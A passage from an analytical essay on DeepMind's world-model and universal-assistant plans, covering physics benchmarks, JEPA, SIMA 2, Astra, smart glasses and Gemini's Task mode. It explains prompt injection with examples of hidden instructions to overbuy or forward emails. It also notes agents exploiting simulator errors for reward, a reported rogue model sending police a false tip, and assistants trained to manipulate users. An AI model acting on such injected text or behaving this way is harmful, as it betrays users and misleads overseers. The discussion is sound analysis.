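*SciWorldBench* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 222 pairs of experiments that differ in one condition, without telling the models the results. For example, an unpeeled orange floats because its peel holds air, while a peeled one sinks. Seedance 2.5 made both oranges float. It was still the best of the ten models tested, showing the correct outcome in 53.8% of videos and in both videos for 24.8% of pairs. The 53.8% is only slightly above the 50% that a model would score if it ignored the changed condition and showed the same clear outcome in both videos of every pair. Such a model would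 get no pairs right. When both of Seedance's videos in a pair had a clear outcome, the outcomes were the same 55.7% of the time.

This test also bears on Hassabis's plan to merge language and video models. NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Super, which handles both text and video, predicted both outcomes correctly in words for 63.1% of pairs but generated both correctly for only 9.0%. When Yang and colleagues put the correct outcome in the prompt, all six open-weight models improved, but the best still got only a third of the pairs right. Gemini's planning in Genie 4 could similarly help by supplying the right sequence of events, but Genie would still have to generate those events.

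Tests closer to robotics found similar problems. *What-If World* (Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 319 pairs based on real images from driving and robot manipulation, and the best scored 51.7%. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 50 chain reactions, then removed, moved or resized an object, or changed its mass. The nine models it tested often failed to change what the intervention should affect while leaving the rest alone. Even without an intervention, the overlap between generated and correct movement averaged 0.194 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 0.043 when the timing also had to match.

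*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures motion directly in 40 tasks. In one, a dropped ball should fall a distance that grows with the square of the time, so if it falls 1 cm in the first interval, it should have fallen 4 cm after two and 9 cm after three. Eight models averaged 26.61 out of 100 on this task, although every clip passed a check for visual continuity. The same models scored between 93 and 99 on water levelling out in connected vessels. The best overall score, again Seedance's, was 57.76. The researchers tested their software on simple animations with correct physics, which averaged 97.53 for physics, so faulty measurement is unlikely to explain most of the failures.

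Some of these tests demand more than intuitive physics. Many adults would not know that a peeled orange sinks, and a child can learn to catch a ball without hearing about squared numbers. The results therefore weaken Hassabis's comparison with a child less than they would weaken a claim of scientific understanding. Only one of these 2026 tests, by Chen and colleagues, included Veo, and none covered Gemini Omni or Genie 4, so they provide little evidence about Google's latest systems.

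However, Hassabis conceded to CNBC that generated physics is not yet accurate enough for robots. The evidence supports him on both points. Models have learned a good deal from watching video about how familiar scenes unfold, but they are unreliable when a small change in conditions should change the result.

### LeCun's objection to predicting pixels

LeCun thinks better video is the wrong goal. In a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he argued that a model should not try to predict every detail of what a camera will see, because many of those details are both unpredictable and irrelevant. For example, nobody can predict how each leaf on a roadside tree will flutter, and a driver does not need to.

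Trying to predict such details can also make a forecast worse. Suppose a ball on a ridge is equally likely to roll one metre to the left or one metre to the right. If training penalises squared error, the best single prediction is the average of −1 and +1, which is 0, where the ball will not end up. In a video, this averaging appears as a blur. Modern generators largely avoid the blur by sampling one possible outcome, but they still have to generate every detail, including all the leaves.

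LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network turns the present scene into a list of numbers, another does the same for the future scene, and a predictor learns to predict the second list from the first. The networks can leave out details, such as leaves, that don't help with prediction. They could also make prediction perfect but useless by giving every scene the same numbers, so training needs an extra rule that keeps the lists informative.

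DeepMind's own MuZero could also leave out detail, but it had a game score to determine what was relevant. In everyday life it is harder to know in advance which details will matter. A hairline crack in a glass may fill only a few pixels, but the glass can break there when someone pours in boiling water. DeepMind could reply to LeCun that a model that has to draw everything is less likely to discard the crack.

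Pictures have practical advantages too. Anyone can see that the peeled orange is floating, but a mistake in a list of numbers may stay hidden until a robot acts on it. An agent that sees through a camera can also practise in a generated world without a special interface. Genie predicts compressed tokens rather than raw pixels, although the tokens must hold enough information to redraw the frame, including the leaves.

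The two approaches can be combined. Rädsch and colleagues cite a method that improves the physics of generated video with a reward from V-JEPA 2, a model of the kind LeCun favours. This gives some support to his view that abstract prediction captures physics that generators miss, but DeepMind could also use the method to improve a generator without abandoning it.

### What SIMA 2 could learn from a faulty world

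Google DeepMind already uses Genie's worlds to train and test SIMA, an agent that follows instructions in 3D environments. In an early trial with Genie 2, researchers generated a scene with a red door and a blue door and told SIMA which one to open. SIMA chose the keyboard and mouse actions, and Genie 2 generated what happened next. In later tests, Genie 3 received only the agent's actions, not its goal.

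SIMA 2 can also practise without a person setting each task. Gemini proposes tasks and scores the attempts, and the agent trains on the experience it collects. *SIMA 2* (2025) reports that the agent could act in new photorealistic Genie 3 worlds and then improved there using only experience it had generated itself. The agent can use only a limited amount of recent history because it has to respond quickly.

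With Genie 4, Google DeepMind has begun trying the same approach for robotics. Gemini 4 Argon writes a plan for a task and passes the steps to Genie as captions while Genie renders the scene. This could produce a lot of practice material cheaply, but a robot that succeeds in a rendered scene may still fail with real objects.

If Genie made pushing a full glass look safer than it is, an agent trained in it would learn to push, and more practice would strengthen the habit. Gemini might not catch the mistake, because it would be scoring the agent in the same inaccurate simulation.

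Training by reward makes this worse, because an agent learns whatever scores best, including actions that score well only because the simulator is wrong. Suppose the agent tries 100 ways of moving the glass. Genie simulates 99 of them correctly, and each of those spills at least 5% of the time. Genie shows the last one never spilling, when it would really spill 60% of the time. The agent will settle on the last one because it scores best in the simulator.

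Google DeepMind warns that objects in Genie 4 can shift or drift over time. If an agent training there puts a cup down, looks away and finds it gone, it might learn not to go back for things it has left.

Practising in many worlds should make an agent less affected by errors that vary between worlds. It would not help with an error Genie makes every time, such as showing peeled oranges floating in water. The agent would discover that error only when it put a real peeled orange in water.

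## Project Astra and the plan for a universal assistant

Hassabis wants world models for an everyday assistant as well as for robots. He showed a prototype of the assistant in May 2024 at I/O, Google's annual developer conference. Its name, Project Astra, stands for "advanced seeing and talking responsive agent". In the demonstration, a user pointed her phone's camera at the things around her and talked with Astra about them. Astra helped her find her glasses because they had appeared in recent video from the phone, Axios reported in *Live* (2024). The demonstration then moved to smart glasses, where Astra helped with a coding problem and suggested a name for a band of a soft toy and a dog, according to ITPro's *Google shows off new smaller generative AI tools*. The demonstration did not show how often the prototype fails.

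Hassabis (2024), in *Gemini breaks new ground with a faster model, longer context, AI agents*, called it a difficult engineering challenge to get the response time down to something conversational. The prototype saved time by doing much of its work before anyone asked a question:

1. It encoded video frames continuously, as they arrived.
2. It combined the video and the user's speech into a single timeline of events.
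3. It cached the timeline, keeping the processed version ready so that it could look things up quickly.

The model's context window, the amount of material it can take in at once, partly determines how far back a timeline like this can reach. The largest window Hassabis announced that day was 2 million tokens, for Gemini 1.5 Pro. If an assistant kept one frame a second and each frame took 250 tokens, that window would hold about 2 hours and 13 minutes. A 16-hour day would fill it more than seven times.

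Hassabis told Kantrowitz that a model should store only the important things, as the brain does. But an assistant that saves space by discarding what seems unimportant at the time will sometimes discard something its user later asks about, such as where they put down their glasses.

### The definition of May 2025

A year later, in Google's *Our vision for building a universal AI assistant*, Hassabis defined the assistant as an AI that is intelligent, understands a person's context, and can plan and act on their behalf across any device. "Intelligent" adds little because he does not say how intelligent, but the other requirements are more demanding.

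Context includes the user's physical surroundings. In January 2025 Hassabis told Semafor that a proper assistant has to understand a person's "spatial-temporal context" as well as language, and that his lab had made Gemini multimodal for this reason. Context also includes a person's plans, habits and correspondence. Google addressed these in January 2026 with Personal Intelligence, which connects Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search, as Benedict Evans (2026) reported. Hassabis described it to Kantrowitz as "baby steps". He wants more than a model with a user's data in its context window. Ideally, the model itself would change as it got to know someone, which requires solving continual learning.

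Unlike a chatbot, an assistant has to plan and act. Google tested these abilities with Project Mariner, a browser agent launched in December 2024. Mariner took frequent screenshots, recognised the buttons and text in them, and clicked or typed. By May 2025 it could work on up to ten tasks at a time, including research, bookings and purchases. If each task took 20 steps and the agent got each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete any one task 82% of the time but all ten only 13% of the time, so a person who handed over ten tasks would still have a lot to check.

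Google closed Mariner in May 2026. Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026) attributes the closure partly to the computing power such agents need, which can make them slow, and to mistakes such as selecting the wrong option. Most of Mariner's features moved to Gemini Agent and Gemini's developer interface.

"Any device" means one assistant that keeps track of a person everywhere. In February 2026 Hassabis told Fortune's editor-in-chief that the same assistant should understand a user's conversations in the car and in the office, and connect them if the user wants (*How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma*, 2026). This requires a shared memory as well as a shared model. Apple, for example, chose Gemini models for its rebuilt assistant, but Evans notes that Google will not see individual users' data. The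 assistant on someone's iPhone could therefore run on Gemini without access to what that person told Gemini at work.

### Does the assistant need a world model?

In the 2025 post, Hassabis wrote that making Gemini a world model is "a critical step" towards the assistant. He cited Genie 2, Veo's intuitive physics and Gemini's work in robotics as signs of progress.

| Task | Memory | Perception | Physical prediction |
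|---|---|---|---|
| Booking a ticket | Dates, budget, preferences | Reading the web page | None |
| Finding mislaid glasses | Where they last appeared | Recognising them | Only if they have moved out of view |
| Warning that a pan is about to boil over | The last minute or so | Watching the foam | Essential |

To book a ticket, the assistant does have to predict some results of its actions, such as that going back a page may lose the seat and that pressing "Pay" is hard to undo. These predictions fit the formula for a world model, with the web page as the state and the click as the action. But a system could make them perfectly without knowing physical facts such as how water pours.

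Astra found the glasses in 2024 using perception and memory, a year before Hassabis called the world model a critical step. Physical prediction becomes useful if the glasses were lying on a newspaper that someone has since carried away. The place where Astra last saw them is then misleading, and it has to work out where they could have slid.

The pan is the example that best supports Hassabis. Suppose the foam is 3 cm below the rim and rising by half a centimetre a second, and the cook needs five seconds to reach the stove. The pan will overflow in six seconds, so the assistant has one second to start speaking. *Google speeds up Gemini AI ahead of smart glasses launch* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Live, Google's voice model until December 2026, took 1.44 seconds to produce its first audio, and that its successor, Gemini 4 Live, takes 0.39 seconds. If an unprompted warning took as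 long as a reply, only the newer model would be in time. Either model would be in time if it recognised the danger ten seconds earlier.

It would also have to avoid false alarms. If 5 of every 100 pans would boil over, and the assistant catches 90% of those but also warns about 10% of the rest, it would give 4.5 correct warnings and 9.5 false ones. About two in three warnings would be wrong, and many cooks would soon stop listening. The assistant could give fewer false alarms if it predicted better, for instance by taking into account that the cook has just turned down the heat.

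A simple foam detector could protect most pans without a general model of the physical world, but a world model might also detect dangers nobody thought to build a detector for, like a tea towel too close to the flame. Hassabis's claim is therefore fairly convincing for a truly universal assistant, which would have to do all three tasks. It is much less convincing for an assistant that people would find useful and pay for, since so much of what they want done is paperwork.

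He could answer that everyday life also involves long plans, which he told Kantrowitz require world models. But someone planning to move house mostly needs to know what landlords and removal firms will do and how prices will change, and a model learns little about this from video of falling objects.

### What reached users by December 2026

Astra's abilities reached the public mainly through Gemini Live, the spoken mode of the Gemini app. Hassabis wrote in May 2025 that Google had been adding video understanding, screen sharing and memory to it. According to HelenTech's *Google、Gemini Live に Spark 連携や Gmail 管理機能を追加* (2026), in August 2026 Google connected it to Personal Intelligence, let users manage Gmail by voice, and linked it to Spark, an agent for longer tasks. Li's *Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking powers Gemini Live, Gmail, & Keep* (2026) reports that the September upgrade also worked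 in Gmail and the note-taking app Keep. Gemini 4 Live began rolling out on 2 December.

Smart glasses took longer. Hassabis told Kantrowitz in January 2026 that a phone was the wrong device for someone who is cooking or walking around a city, and that a universal assistant could be the "killer app" that earlier glasses had lacked. He expected the first pairs "maybe by the summer". Google opened pre-orders on 12 November for frames designed by Warby Parker and Gentle Monster and engineered by Samsung (Izadi, 2026, *See our intelligent eyewear lineup and pre-order your pair*), and scheduled sales to start on 10 December. The glasses work only with US and South Korean accounts (Kowalski, 2026, *Gemini 4 Live Starts Rolling Out*).

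The glasses start at $395 and have a 12-megapixel camera, speakers and microphones, but no screen. Ars Technica, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Pushes Privacy Angle As Gemini-Powered Smartglasses Debut* (2026), describes a wearer asking for recommendations in front of a bookshelf, or looking at a poster so that Gemini can add the event to a calendar. These uses need perception and some personal context, but not physical prediction. The wearer has to start Gemini by tapping the frame or saying "Hey Gemini", so it cannot warn anyone about a pan it was never asked to watch.

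Leaving the camera on would solve that problem, but the recording that helps someone find a lost pair of glasses would also show everyone who walked through the room. Google says its AI glasses have a tamper-resistant recording light, redact faces automatically, and restrict real-time facial recognition and livestreaming. It also promises not to use captured photos or videos for AI training or targeted advertising. Google has a commercial reason to protect privacy, since its product chief for such devices said people "won't wear" them if privacy isn't protected, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's XR product chief warns 'people won't wear' new AI glasses*.

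Hassabis's 2025 post mentions a large research project on the ethics of assistants without naming it. He probably meant *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024). Its lead author, Iason Gabriel, is a philosopher at Google DeepMind, and Google interviewed him on the subject two months before the post, in *Thinking through the ethics of AI assistants with Iason Gabriel* (2025). Gabriel and colleagues judge privacy by whether information flows in a way that suits the setting where someone shared it. A friend who talks about an illness over dinner expects the person across the table to hear, but not that person's assistant. The recording light shows the friend that the camera is on, but doesn't give the friend a say in what the assistant remembers.

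They also distinguish trust in an assistant's competence from trust that it will act in the user's interest. Misplaced trust in competence is a particular danger with Guided Vision, a feature of the glasses that describes the surroundings aloud for people with visual impairments. A blind wearer who asks whether a path is clear may have no way to check the answer. Faster and more natural speech could make people trust an assistant more without making it more accurate, much as viewers could learn little about Sora's physics from how realistic its videos looked.

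### When the assistant can spend money

Google introduced Spark in May 2026 for subscribers paying $100 a month. It runs in the cloud around the clock, connects only to apps the user authorises, and at first worked only with Google's services. By late July, US subscribers to a cheaper plan were getting it too. It was still unavailable in the UK, Switzerland, Nigeria and the European Economic Area (Sharma, 2026, *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access*).

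On 17 November Google began adding a free Task mode to the Gemini app in the US, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India (Bonggolto, 2026, *Google just made its best Gemini agent free*). Task mode can draw on a user's emails, calendar, files, passwords and payment cards. When Josh Woodward, the Google vice president in charge of the app, asked it to book a car service, it phoned two dealerships at once, waited on hold and made an appointment in under five minutes, according to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026). It also traced a surprising $389 electricity bill to a heat pump that was switching on at peak prices.

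In February, Hassabis had told Fortune that people might start delegating whole tasks to agents by the end of the year, and Task mode largely supports that prediction. However, Woodward chose the examples, and they do not show how often the agent fails. Calls and card payments are also limited to the US, and the calls do not work in five states. Rijo (2026) asks in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* whether websites will let the agent finish the job, since a shop can refuse to deal with it. OpenAI and Meta also offer competing personal agents.

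An agent with a payment card and an email account can do damage by mistake or because someone has hijacked it. The usual way to hijack one is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. A web page selling phone chargers might contain invisible instructions for any AI to buy the most expensive model, or an email might contain instructions to forward the user's last ten messages. The attack works because a language model receives its user's instructions and the stranger's text in the same form, and may follow the stranger's instructions. Task mode is an attractive target because it combines private data, text from strangers and the power to act.

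Google's safeguards limit the damage. Task mode runs in a sandbox, an environment closed off from other systems. Users can set a hard spending cap, and on supported cards the agent pays with digital tokens instead of card details. When Gemini phones a business, it immediately discloses that it is an AI, and businesses can opt out of such calls.

A $50 spending cap prevents a hijacked agent from spending $500, but the agent can still waste $45 on the wrong charger. The cap also doesn't restrict messages. In October, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning* (2026) mentioned Anthropic's discovery that a rogue AI model had sent police a false tip about a homicide. No spending limit would have stopped the tip, because sending it was free. Asking the user to approve every message would help, although users who must approve everything may soon approve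 without reading.

Hassabis has been fairly open about these dangers. In May 2026 he said he would not recommend OpenClaw, a popular agent that people run on their own computers, for any real work, because it was "just very insecure" and might leak everything (Fast Company Middle East's *Demis Hassabis isn't shying away from AI's biggest questions*, 2026). In Dublin that October, after he had stopped running his lab day to day, he called the year's hacks by AI agents "early warning shots". He thought current systems were not powerful enough to do major damage, but that bigger incidents could come within a year or two if security did not catch up (The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'*, 2026).

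He also argues, more hopefully, that competition will make agents safer. In January he told Axios that business customers were pushing AI companies for stronger guarantees about security and sensitive data, and that this pressure could be a "training run" for the greater risks of autonomous agents. His argument is plausible for banks and insurers, which can test a product and negotiate a contract, but someone using a free Task mode can't do either. The same competition also rewards companies for releasing agents early.

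### Whom the assistant works for

Hassabis made these remarks in the week after OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT. He said that Gemini had "no plans" for ads. Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads* (2026) quotes him as saying that he saw nothing wrong with advertising in general, but that an assistant should ideally be technology that "works for you as an individual", and nobody had fully worked out how ads fit with that. He told Kantrowitz that people who might share their lives with an assistant need to be confident that it is acting in their interest, and that ads must not confuse them about what it is recommending.

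Gabriel and colleagues frame the question around four parties: the assistant, its user, its developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it favours one of them too much at another's expense. For example, it can put its developer ahead of its user, or its user ahead of society by helping with a fraud. The phrase "works for you" rules out only the first failure.

An assistant could manipulate its user without showing advertisements. Gabriel and colleagues distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons they can assess. An assistant that can read someone's calendar and email may be able to detect when she has had a terrible week and is most likely to agree to an expensive holiday. If its developer trains it to increase bookings, it could learn to suggest the holiday at that moment without anyone intending it.

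Hassabis defends ads in Google Search by arguing that people who search have a clear intention, whereas an assistant is supposed to act for its user. That distinction is hard to apply to Google's own products. Its "Buy for Me" feature automatically completes a purchase once an item meets the user's conditions on price and brand. Chen (2026) reports in *Google Buy for Me Lets Gemini Auto-Purchase* that the feature has been rolling out in both Search and the Gemini app in the US since November 2025.

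Automatic buying also removes a protection that search results provide. A shopper who sees ten chargers can ignore the one labelled as an ad, but if her assistant has already bought a charger, she sees only that one. If it works and came at a discount, she has no reason to suspect that a shop with no commercial ties to Google had a better one. To find out, she would have to look at the options the assistant rejected, which is part of the shopping she asked it to do.
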